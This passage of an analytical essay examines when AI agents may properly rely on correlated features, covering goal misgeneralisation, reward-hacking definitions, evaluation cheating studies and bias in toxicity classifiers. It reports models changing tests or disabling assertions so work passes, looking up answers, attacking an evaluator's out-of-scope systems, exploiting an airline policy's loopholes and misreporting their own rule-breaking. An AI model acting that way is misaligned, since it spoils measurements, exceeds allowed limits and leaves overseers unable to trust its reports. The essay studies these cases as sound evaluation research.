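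The arithmetic so far assumes that the agent uses the cue the same way whether or not the cue still holds. An agent that could tell when the cue had changed would do better. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how a classifier can do this without labels from the new setting.

Its main example uses pictures of handwritten digits, which the classifier has to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are deliberately flipped, so shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in every setting. The digits are also coloured red or green. Colour predicts the label better than shape does, but its link to the label changes from one setting to another. Earlier methods discarded colour for that reason, which limits them to 75% accuracy.

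The alternative is to let shape teach the classifier what colour means in the new setting. The classifier guesses each digit's label from shape, then checks how often colour agrees with the guess. Suppose they agree in 30% of the pictures. If colour matches the true label in a share c of them, then

0.75c + 0.25 × (1 − c) = 0.30

which gives c = 0.10. Colour now points the wrong way nine times in ten, so a classifier that reverses it will be right 90% of the time, well above the 75% from shape. According to *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, even a stable feature that does barely better than chance is enough to learn the best use of the unstable one, given enough unlabelled data.

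The proof requires the two features to be independent once the label and the setting are fixed. If guesses based on shape were wrong more often on red digits, the rate of agreement would be misleading. The agent also has to keep learning during deployment. The Pong agents could in principle have checked the paddle against the ball, which was on the screen, but their training was over and they could not revise how much they relied on the paddle. For an agent that keeps adjusting, a test of its first few attempts after a change may make its reliance look worse than it is.

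Other unstable features do no harm because the network never learns to rely on them. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, built training images by stacking two small pictures. The network had to tell whether the lower one showed a coat or a dress. The upper one matched the label perfectly in training, and the researchers blanked it out for the test. When the upper picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, accuracy fell from 99.95% to 50.75%, roughly chance. When it was an aeroplane or a car, accuracy hardly moved, from 99.12% to 98.95%. Judging by how many layers the network needed before its answer settled, the digits were easier to classify than the clothes, and the vehicles were harder.

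Murali and colleagues conclude that comparing training with deployment cannot separate benign spurious features from harmful ones, because the digits and the vehicles lose their link to the label in the same way. They are right that the link breaks in the same way for both, but the network relied on the digits and made almost no use of the vehicles. Tanaka and colleagues reserve "shortcut" for features a model relies on, so their definition correctly counts the digits as a shortcut and the vehicles as benign. For auditors, this means that a correlate likely to break in deployment is a fault only if the agent relies on it, and that a list of such correlates can't be carried over from one agent to the next. For example, Murali and colleagues describe a white patch whose position gives away the label, which misleads an ordinary network but is harmless to one whose design makes it insensitive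 to position.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

The best-known failure under changed conditions comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on new levels generated by a program, with the coin always against a wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still ran and jumped competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the reward.

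Since the coin always lay against the end wall, an agent could have learned either to run to the wall or to keep going right. To find out which it had learned, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

This would have been hard to see from scores alone, because an agent that runs right reaches many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference may just reflect that the trained agent had learned to avoid lava and monsters. An auditor needs a baseline like this to tell whether a middling score reflects partial success.

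On the deployment view, moving right is a good policy for levels where the coin is at the end and a shortcut for levels where it isn't. Neither case is exploitation, because the agent does what the designers wanted when the coin is at the end, and when the coin is elsewhere, the agent loses reward and the designers don't get what they wanted either.

Agents improved greatly when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the original failure, spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. Agents needed more variety in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese in the upper right corner, and they kept using location as a guide until the cheese appeared across quite a large region during training. So an auditor can't assume that a little variety in training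 has removed a shortcut.

Another of their games shows how the deployment view differs from the causal one. The agent earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Keys cause chests to open in both versions, so a causal test would pass them as a feature. The number of keys worth collecting changed, so an auditor would need to know the ratio of keys to chests in deployment to foresee the wasted effort.

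### Easier games that agents lose

The CoinRun test covered one game with one change, but Blüml and colleagues, whose lazy-opponent version of Pong came up earlier, ran the same kind of test on agents in 17 Atari games, with up to four variations of each. Their tool, HackAtari, changes a game by overwriting cells in its memory while it runs. At the time of their paper, it offered more than 224 variations on more than 33 games.

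They also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with at least eight people per game. The paper variously gives the total as 128, 134 and 160. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 as a baseline, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. People improved on 13 of the 15 games and did slightly worse on one. They did clearly worse only on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze, and even there they lost less of their score than the agents did.

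The table gives typical scores on the original game and then on the variation, for people and for agents trained with two of the algorithms.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, with the cars standing still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, with the ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, without monkeys or falling coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
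| Boxing, with the player's figure coloured red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, with a different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

In Freeway, the most striking case, the player guides a chicken across a motorway. With the traffic stopped, almost nothing can go wrong, yet the PPO agents lost most of their score. IMPALA coped with that change, but its scores fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents trained on these games consistently learn shortcuts.

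That conclusion is probably too strong for some of the games. An earlier study, *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), also trained PPO agents directly on the changed games as a control. On Pong with the lazy opponent, agents trained on the original game scored −12.6 and agents trained on the changed game scored 18.1, so PPO can learn the changed game. On Kangaroo without enemies, both groups scored 0. Removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them, which leaves a long climb to the first reward that PPO evidently failed to learn in the time allowed. A score of 0 on that version is therefore weak evidence of which features the original agents relied on.

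A defender of the deployment view would object that an agent that plays only standard Freeway will never meet stopped traffic, so its policy is fine by the deployment criterion. I think this objection is correct but limited.

But researchers mostly train agents on Atari games to learn what a training method can do elsewhere, and for that purpose the agents' failure on easier versions is a bad sign.

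### Shifts that the agent causes

In the examples so far, somebody else changed the conditions, by moving a coin or stopping the traffic. An agent can also change them by its own actions. In the recordings used to train the braking network, the dashboard indicator was good evidence of a hazard because a human who could see the road had just braked. Once the network drives, even on the same road, the indicator comes on only when the network brakes, so it no longer provides any information about the road.

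The same thing happens to a measure of success when an agent starts to optimise it. In the earlier example of the firm that pays drivers for a record free of hard stops, suppose every careful driver has a clean record, and a careless driver has one only if he unplugs the sensor.

| | Careful | Careless, sensor on | Careless, sensor unplugged | Correlation between clean record and care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
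| Before the bonus | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.98 |
| After the bonus | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.27 |

An analyst who checked the measure before the firm introduced the bonus would have found it excellent, because unplugging was too rare to matter until drivers had a reason to do it. A correlation in old data is therefore weak evidence of how well a proxy (a measure that stands in for the true goal) will track that goal once an agent is pursuing the proxy.

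Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that it is nearly impossible to choose a proxy that no agent could exploit at the expense of the goal. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the agent may choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

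For example, suppose an agent divides its time among three jobs, with true values of 3, 2 and 0 an hour and proxy values of 3, 1 and 0. Both measures rank the jobs in the same order. But an agent that spends all its time on the second job earns a true value of 2 and a proxy value of 1, while one that splits its time evenly between the first and third earns 1.5 on both. The split scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. The conflict would disappear if the agent had to pick one job and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies exist when the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from.

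An auditor cannot use hackability in this sense to determine whether an agent has exploited anything. In the example, an agent that maximises the proxy will spend all its time on the first job, which is also the best choice by the true measure, so the agent is blameless even though the proxy is hackable. Since almost every proxy is hackable, an auditor who treated hackability as evidence of exploitation would flag almost every agent.

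*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by the results of optimisation. The definition uses a reference policy, such as the behaviour of ordinary drivers before the bonus, and has two conditions. The proxy must correlate with the true reward across the situations that the reference policy meets, and optimising the proxy must lead to a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy did. The delivery firm meets both conditions, because the correlation was initially 0.98 and the share of careful drivers fell from 60% to 40%. The agent with three jobs does not meet the second condition, because no policy earns more true reward than the one it settles on.

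They also proved a limit on how bad things can get. Measure each reward in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let r be the correlation there. Then

change in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [change in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × D)]

where D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's situations differ from the reference policy's. D grows very large when the new policy spends much of its time in situations that the reference policy rarely entered. In the delivery example, the jump in unplugging from 1% to 50% accounts for nearly all of it. The formula allows care to fall by up to about 0.41 standard deviations, and that is almost exactly how far it fell. An auditor can take a practical hint from this: an agent that earns a high proxy reward in familiar situations is less worrying than one that earns it somewhere the reference policy hardly ever went.

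The definition applies to whole policies, so it can miss particular acts. Suppose that after the bonus, 65% of drivers were careful and 5% cheated by unplugging their sensors. The firm would be better off than before, so by this definition no reward hacking would have occurred. The verdict also depends on the reference policy. An agent can easily beat a poor one and may still be getting much of its reward by exploitation.

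### Choosing which distributions count

Every feature fails under some conditions. Brake lamps are uninformative when the bulbs have blown, and the ball's position is useless in a version of Pong where the ball is invisible. But every correlate that an agent learned was informative in training. A critic can therefore object that the deployment view only moves the problem, because someone has to choose which distributions count, and that choice determines whether a feature is judged a harmful shortcut. A developer will be tempted to choose a narrow range, and an opponent of the system a wide one.

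Choosing the range of deployment conditions involves judgment, but facts constrain it. A delivery firm knows which roads its vans use, and the developer of a coding agent can sample the projects that customers bring. An auditor can fix the range before testing, so that nobody adjusts it to suit the result, and then count how often the cue fails within it. Where the range is uncertain, the auditor can publish a threshold instead of a verdict, such as "Relying on this cue is worthwhile if it fails in fewer than one case in six." A developer and a critic can both accept that claim while they argue about how often the cue fails. The same method covers rare disasters, because a large loss lowers the threshold.

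This view works less well when other people can choose the conditions. The language-model agent that searched the web whenever it saw a meaningless label was unaffected as long as maths problems arrived without the label. But anyone who learned of this behaviour could attach the label to every problem and run up the owner's bill. A low failure rate in past data does not predict the future rate when there is an adversary, so the auditor should assume that the cue will fail whenever someone gains by making it fail.

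Even complete knowledge of deployment would not settle some cases. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that held a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The agent had learned the right thing if the task was to find yellow objects, but not if it was to find lines. Langosco and colleagues note that when training fits several solutions equally well, practitioners may have to supply further information to choose between them. An auditor who knew exactly how many red lines and yellow gems the agent would meet would still have to find out which of the two the people who set the task wanted it to fetch.

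## The view that the designer's intent and the task's rules decide

On the intent view, an agent may properly use a correlated feature if doing so counts as doing the task as its designers understood it. The maze task's designers, for example, could settle whether the agent should have fetched the red line or the yellow gem by saying which they meant. Designers may write their understanding down as rules or leave most of it unsaid.

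The best argument for this view is that a score is evidence of an ability only if the agent earned it in the way the designers meant to measure. Suppose an examiner tests two learner drivers' eyesight by asking them to read a parked car's number plate. One reads it through her glasses. The other can't make it out, but he memorised the plates in the car park that morning. Both needed help to give the right answer. The examiner wants to know who can see well enough to drive, so he should pass only the learner with glasses, who will wear them on the road.

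Much of what people know about language-model agents comes from tests in which an evaluator gives an agent a task and some tools, and a program scores the result. In *Background*, the introduction to its study of cheating, the US standards agency NIST gives two ways in which unintended solutions spoil the scores: results may not carry over to other settings, and comparisons become unfair to models that keep to the spirit of the instructions. The effect can be large. Scale AI, a company that also runs evaluations, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked the website that hosted many of those benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

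### How three evaluators define cheating

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a study from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what evaluators intend a task to measure and how they implemented it, so that the solution "subverts the validity of the measurement". A model can cheat in this sense without breaking an explicit rule or understanding that anyone would object. NIST explains that only the evaluator's intent matters to the definition, because a score can mislead readers whatever the model understood.

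The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts more weight on limits on the model's actions. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), a model cheats if it takes an out-of-scope or explicitly disallowed action to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. AISI does not use the label to imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

METR, another independent evaluator, describes in a passage quoted by NIST how it caught models trying to raise their scores by modifying the tests or scoring code, getting hold of an answer used to check their work, or exploiting other loopholes in the task environment. This description lists observed conduct and ends with a catch-all, so it gives less guidance on new cases than the other two.

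| | CAISI | AISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes an action cheating | It solves the task in a way that spoils the measurement | It leaves the task's scope or breaks a stated rule to reach a goal by a shortcut | It seeks a higher score through the tests, the scoring code, a stored answer or another loophole |
| Does a failed attempt count? | Not under the definition, though CAISI lists failed attempts separately | Yes | Yes |
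| What it leaves out | Out-of-scope actions that do not affect a score | Loopholes inside the scope that no rule forbids | Broken rules that have nothing to do with the score |

One incident shows how the definitions differ. AISI misconfigured a hacking test so that no model could solve it. One model was so persistent that it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI counts this as cheating because the systems were out of scope. CAISI's definition does not cover it, because the model solved nothing and so did not spoil a measurement.

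In the other incident, CAISI discovered that agents had taken the answer to a hacking puzzle from a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. A score earned that way does not measure hacking skill, so the incident meets CAISI's definition. Under AISI's definition, the verdict depends on whether the task's scope included reading that file.

Auditors should therefore use CAISI's definition to decide whether to trust a score, and AISI's to check whether an agent stays within its limits.

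### Which part of the intent an agent violated

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes how CAISI used language models to search its old logs for cheating. People then confirmed each successful case. These cases made up about 0.3% of logs on two of the benchmarks and 4.8% on the third. Hamin and Edelman treat these figures as lower bounds. Three of the cases show that designers can have intentions about the information an agent uses, the result it produces and the methods it uses.

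The first benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real bugs in open-source software that have since been fixed. CAISI gave agents internet access so that they could install the packages a project needs. On two tasks, OpenAI's o3 used this access to read a later version of the code, which contained the fix. A programmer facing a new bug can't do that, because no later version exists, and the designers meant the agent to work without this information. Installing a required package or reading documentation also takes information from the internet, but working programmers do both, and CAISI counts them as legitimate.

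The same command can be legitimate or a cheat, depending on how it is used. In some runs, o3 got the later code by installing the newest version of the library with a package manager, the tool CAISI had opened internet access for. Claude Opus 4 searched a project's version history, as programmers often do, and came across a later change to tests related to the bug it was working on. CAISI found no run in which Claude Opus 4 had seen the official fix, and did not list these searches among the successful cheats.

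Another case from the same benchmark involves an assertion, a line of code that stops a program when some condition does not hold. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug in which an assertion failed because certain keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the assertion, and the tests passed. The agent used ordinary information and tools, but it did not produce the program the designers wanted, one that handles the overlap. If the assertion itself had been wrong, perhaps because it rejected input that the program should accept, removing it could have been the correct repair. An auditor who reads only that the agent "disabled a failing check" cannot tell whether the repair was correct.

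The third case comes from CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can attack a server through a known security flaw. In one task, the designers intended GPT-4o to craft a request that would send the server into an endless loop, but the model flooded the server with random data instead. It passed because the scoring program only checked whether the server had stopped responding. CAISI considers it legitimate to study the server's source code for weak points, since human researchers often do so.

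Flooding the server passes the causal test because it does stop the server from responding, and it may pass the deployment test because it would also work on some real servers. The objection is that the score should have measured whether GPT-4o could turn a description of a flaw into a working attack, which flooding doesn't require.

An auditor may have to infer an agent's purpose, which is less certain than observing its actions. CAISI gave agents a copy of the server's source code for local testing, and some of them edited it to remove protections. CAISI lists this as unsuccessful cheating, presumably because it took the edits as an attempt to weaken the real server. But the edits alone do not show that purpose, since an engineer might also switch off a protection in a test copy to see what lies behind it.

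### Counting acts or judging purposes

Auditors can count specific acts instead of guessing at purposes. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight language models nine programming problems with faulty tests. Most of the tests rejected some valid answers, and some contained wrong data. Agents were allowed to read two test files, but a run counted as reward hacking if the agent changed either file or hard-coded an answer, even if its solution was correct.

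Gomez gives good reasons for this rule. She could set it before seeing any results, and it does not depend on a later judgement about which solutions are correct. It also matches the policy some of the agents received, which prohibited changing the tests whatever the outcome.

The rule flags many runs in which the agent solved the problem. In the four main conditions, agents changed test files in 95 runs. The submitted solution was correct in 70 of these, and in ten it was wrong but passed the altered test. In the other 15, the solution was wrong but did not pass, or Gomez could not classify the run. Changing a test that rejects a valid answer may be a repair, but the agents disclosed the change in their submission in only three of the 95 runs. That supports the act-based rule to some extent, because the owner of a test needs to know that someone has changed it, even if the code is right.

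The table shows how the totals change if correct solutions are excluded. Each condition had 360 runs. The "reporting tool" let the agent tell a human reviewer that something was wrong with the task.

| What the agents had | Hacking under the act-based rule | Without changed tests where the solution was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither policy nor reporting tool | 85 (23.6%) | 55 (15.3%) |
| Reporting tool only | 54 (15.0%) | 38 (10.6%) |
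| One short instruction not to hack | 61 (16.9%) | 28 (7.8%) |
| Written policy only | 35 (9.7%) | 17 (4.7%) |
| Written policy and reporting tool | 19 (5.3%) | 13 (3.6%) |

The combination works best whether we count every changed test or exclude correct solutions, and it cuts hacking by about three quarters. The short instruction looks slightly worse than the reporting tool by the first count and better by the second. That instruction defined reward hacking as getting a passing score without a correct, general solution, so 33 of the 61 flagged runs were not hacking by the definition these agents were given.

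Gomez counted 11 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 45 runs as hacking without the instruction and 22 with it. The instruction seems to have backfired, but in 16 of those 22 runs the model changed a test and still submitted a correct solution. The longer policy named changes to tests as a violation, so an agent that changed a test under that policy broke a rule it had been given access to.

In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) instead judged what the agent was trying to do. They ran 14 models eight times each on 26 long engineering tasks and reviewed all 2,912 trials. They counted an attempted exploit when the agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering. Agents were allowed to reuse public methods and code. They found attempted exploits in 38 trials, or 1.3%.

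It also found eleven borderline cases that Cole and colleagues did not count. In some, the agent had run its own measurements through an altered copy of a checker, or briefly edited a local build script. Neither could affect the score, because a separate program graded the work with clean copies of everything. Cole and colleagues published the list, so readers who disagree can count them, which would raise the rate to at most 1.7%.

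Even some of the counted cases are debatable. One task was to write a program that turns unfamiliar engineering drawings into editable 3D models. In ten trials, the agent's program looked up the name of the part's family and returned a stored model from the public worked examples, or a template cut from one. Copying public material was generally fine on this benchmark, but here it replaced the work the task was meant to require. Cole and colleagues call these lookups the least clear-cut kind of case. Without them, the total drops to 28 trials, and one model, Kimi K3.1, goes from several attempts to none.

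Judging purposes can be the stricter approach. Gomez detected changed tests by comparing each file at the start and end of a run, so an agent could alter a test, use it and restore it without being flagged. Cole and colleagues count even attempts that the agent later reversed.

Other auditors can reproduce a count of acts, but it counts rule violations and should not be read as a count of exploitation. An audit can avoid the choice, as Gomez did, by applying the act-based rule and then publishing how many of the flagged runs contained correct work.

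### Unstated intent

The main objection to the intent view is that designers often don't state their intent. An agent may then have no way to know what they wanted, and an auditor may supply an intention that nobody had before the run.

CAISI's own instructions had this problem. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the instructions for CVE-Bench did not require agents to use the specified flaw. They forbade looking up "any additional information" about it, although CAISI thought it reasonable for agents to download the server's source code. An auditor who applied those instructions literally could have cleared the agent that flooded the server and flagged one that downloaded the code, the opposite of what CAISI wanted.

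A defender can correctly answer that the flood invalidated the score whether or not a rule forbade it. That is enough for an evaluator deciding whether to discard a result, but it does not show that GPT-4o ignored its instructions. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about the agent's conduct needs more evidence.

Agents' own answers about whether they broke the rules are unreliable. AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited in its hacking tests, which had a defined scope and rules. The models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. When they did acknowledge it, they often said it was allowed, which AISI says may reflect genuine misunderstanding.

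Misunderstanding cannot explain every case, because in some transcripts the model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. In many others, its written reasoning did not discuss the action, so the model may have misread the rules, not cared about them, or not considered them.

### An airline's rule and its purpose

The objection becomes harder to answer when the people involved want different things. In November 2025, Anthropic reported such a case in the system card (a published account of a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.5. In a test from the τ²-bench benchmark, the model played an airline's customer service agent. The airline did not allow changes to basic economy bookings, and the benchmark's expected response was to refuse them.

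Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways around the rule. It sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification". At other times it used another rule, which let every passenger change cabin. It upgraded the customer to a class that permitted flight changes, changed the flight, and sometimes moved the customer back down. The benchmark marked both as failures.

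Anthropic described the behaviour in two different ways. The system card describes it as exploiting loopholes against the policy's apparent intent, and as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)" and says the benchmark counted it as a failure because nobody had anticipated it. The announcement adds that similar behaviour could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

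Which description is right depends on why the airline had the rule. If it wanted customers who need flexibility to pay for it, a customer who upgrades and then changes flights has done what the airline hoped. If it wanted basic economy bookings to stay fixed, the upgrade defeats the rule's purpose. Moving the customer back down afterwards is harder to defend under the first reason, because the customer would not stay in the more flexible class. The airline is fictional, so no one can find out which reason it had. The benchmark's designers wanted the agent to refuse the change the customer wanted.

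This uncertainty affected the comparison between models. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70%. On Anthropic's corrected version, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. Anthropic fixed several kinds of error at once, so the loopholes account for an unknown part of the difference. Anthropic recommends against using the original tasks to compare models.

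The case also shows that an unexpected solution need not violate the designers' intent. Designers usually have one solution in mind but want to measure something broader. An auditor should therefore compare the agent's work with the task's purpose, because comparing it only with the reference answer would penalise agents for finding good solutions the designers had missed.

### Writing down the scope before the run

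Defenders of the intent view can answer much of the objection by asking designers to write down the scope and permitted means before the run. CAISI recommends stating "all and only" the rules evaluators intend to enforce. Omitting a rule can let an agent cheat, while adding an unnecessary one can stop it from using legitimate methods, so that its score understates what it could do in practice.

CAISI's revised instructions for CVE-Bench, for example, allow agents to download and inspect the source code, but not to look up detailed analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. Agents must exploit the described flaw, and bringing the server down in any other way counts as failure. CAISI's automated reviewers also made fewer false accusations when the instructions were clearer.

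Evaluators can enforce some limits technically. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, so agents can't look up a later version of the code. On hacking tests, where agents have more legitimate uses for the internet, it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

A list of forbidden methods will always have gaps, so the designers should state the purpose too. When Anthropic tested this on the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes once the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, including indirect ones.

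Rerunning a task with a clearer rule can also help an auditor judge whether an agent had misunderstood. If the behaviour stops, the agent may have misunderstood, or it may have known what the designers wanted but needed an explicit prohibition to comply. If the behaviour continues, misunderstanding is less likely. In Gomez's study, four of the eight models stopped hacking when they had the written policy, and six did when they also had the reporting tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro still hacked in 11 of 45 runs with both. It was also the only model that altered a test so that a wrong solution passed, which it did six times in the two conditions with the policy.

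The reporting tool matters because rules can conflict with the task. An agent told to pass every test and leave the tests alone cannot do both if a test is wrong. Gomez's policy told agents not to complete the task in such a conflict, or to report the conflict if they had the tool. Agents solved 52.5% of problems with the policy and the tool, about the same as the 50.6% they solved with neither. The instructions also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from that advice and how much from the tool.

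Writing the intent down also helps with game-playing agents, even though they cannot read it. Before testing their agent, the maze researchers could have recorded that it should fetch a diagonal line of any colour. Going to the yellow gem would then have counted as a failure to learn the task, and nobody could have chosen the interpretation after seeing the result.

Even complete rules do not show how serious a violation is. AISI uses the same word for a model that searches the internet for a solution and one that attacks a computer outside the test. An evaluator who simply discarded both results would treat a spoiled measurement and a possible security breach as the same problem.

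## The view that harm decides, even when a feature is predictive and stable

On the harm view, an agent may properly use a correlate only if relying on it causes no unacceptable harm. Predictive accuracy, a stable correlation and the designers' approval do not excuse such harm. For example, if a bank wants to turn away Black applicants and its software uses their addresses to do so, the software is doing what its designers intended, but the harm still makes that use improper.

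The best reason for this view is that the people harmed by an agent's use of a feature often had no say in the task, the score or the conditions of use. An agent can work reliably and do what its designers want while harming them. Asking about harm also lets an evaluator distinguish looking up an answer from attacking someone's computer, whereas AISI uses a single word for cheating that covers both.

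### Toxicity detection

Many websites use toxicity classifiers, programs that score comments for abusiveness. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained one on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each marked by human raters as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and early versions of the classifier gave harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" high toxicity scores.

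The word "gay" did predict toxicity in the dataset. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) counts 868 comments that contain it, of which 57.4% (about 498) are toxic and about 370 are innocent. If a site could see only that word, deleting all 868 comments would be more accurate than keeping them. The correlation is also stable because, as Bell and Wang point out, minorities are the target of much online abuse. But the policy would delete about 370 innocent comments, all from people who had mentioned one group.

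Under the causal view, a classifier is also at fault if it penalises the word itself. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) report in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that toxicity classifiers rate "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic. Swapping the word does not make the sentence abusive, so the score should not change. Under the deployment view, an auditor can count each wrongful deletion as a loss, but the total does not show that the losses fall on one group. The harm view differs in that the auditor must find out which groups bear the losses.

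The problem persisted in 2024, when Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). They swapped identity terms in otherwise identical sentences. Most minority terms raised the score, LGBTQIA+ terms most of all, but the effect was small for some groups, and Latinx terms often scored lower than their "white" counterparts.

Error rates varied greatly between services. On one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 comments about Jewish people, although only half were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 non-toxic ones. That dataset contains many machine-written comments designed to be hard to classify, so error rates on a real site may be quite different. High error rates also don't prove that the identity term caused the errors. Google's service had very high error rates for comments about Muslims, but swapping the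 identity terms did not reveal the large penalty Hartmann and colleagues expected. They suspect that other words in the comments were responsible.

Services that rely on identity terms also miss indirect attacks on a group. On the same dataset, Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless comments but missed 75.4% of toxic ones. The services can therefore harm minorities both by deleting their harmless comments and by leaving up coded insults against them.

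### Proxy discrimination

Fairness researchers developed tools for this problem in lending and hiring, where deleting race from a program's inputs achieves little if other inputs reveal it. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, split the question into a factual part and a moral one. A program makes "proxy use" of a protected attribute, such as race, if some intermediate result inside it is strongly associated with the attribute and affects the output. If a person then judges that use unacceptable, it counts as proxy discrimination.

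Two of their imaginary banks show why the factual part can require looking inside the program. The first lends to people in certain zip codes, some mainly white and others mainly Black, so its choice of areas has nothing to do with race. The second favours mainly white areas but disguises this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably decline. Offers are uncorrelated with race at both banks, so an auditor who compared only offer rates would pass them both. However, the second bank's program contains a step that separates applicants by race, and the first bank's does not.

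Datta and colleagues require the association to run in both directions. At the first bank, an applicant's zip code also predicts race, but race does not predict whether the applicant lives in one of the favoured areas. Without this condition, almost any program with enough inputs would count as using a proxy, because the inputs together usually reveal race. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) similarly distinguishes whether a feature could serve as a proxy from whether it is used as one.

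The moral judgement can excuse proxy use. Under US law, as Datta and colleagues describe it, business necessity sometimes justifies a practice that would otherwise be unlawful. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a court found that an employer discriminated against Black employees by requiring a high-school diploma for positions where it had little to do with competence. Datta and colleagues do not count a voluntary attribute such as hair style as a proxy, even if it correlates strongly with race. Many people would reject that exception, and they could do so without disputing any fact about the program.

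### Permitted and forbidden paths

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, apply the moral judgement to the routes by which an attribute influences a decision. Their example is admission to the University of California, Berkeley, which once admitted a lower share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and once researchers adjusted for this, women did slightly better than men. A small causal graph has two paths from gender to the decision:

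permitted: gender → choice of department → admission

forbidden: gender → admission

The choice of department is a "resolving variable", meaning one that gender influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if gender affects it by any path that does not pass through such a variable. Admissions officers who marked women down for being women would create such a path, however well gender predicted grades. The data do not show whether gender's influence on department choice is acceptable. Someone who believed that the university had steered women towards the competitive departments could refuse to count department choice as resolving, and would then treat the path through it as discriminatory too.

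The same reasoning applies to toxicity. A mention of a group may raise the score if the comment attacks the group, because the site wants to remove attacks, but the mention should not raise the score directly.

Recorded decisions may not provide enough information to draw the causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no test based only on observed data can determine in general whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even when the resolving variables are specified. Two different causal graphs can produce identical data when only one of them contains discrimination.

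The auditor also has to choose a default for features that nobody has discussed. A sceptic treats every path from the protected attribute as suspect unless a resolving variable lies on it. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a "benevolent" view, in which every path is acceptable unless it passes through a designated proxy, such as an applicant's name.

Removing a proxy's influence can require the program to use the proxy. Suppose interviewers rate job applicants and take off five points for certain names. Let "name" be 1 for those names and 0 for others. In the linear case that Kilbertus and colleagues work through, the equations have this form:

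rating = β × name + other influences

score = a × rating + b × name

total effect of the name on the score = aβ + b

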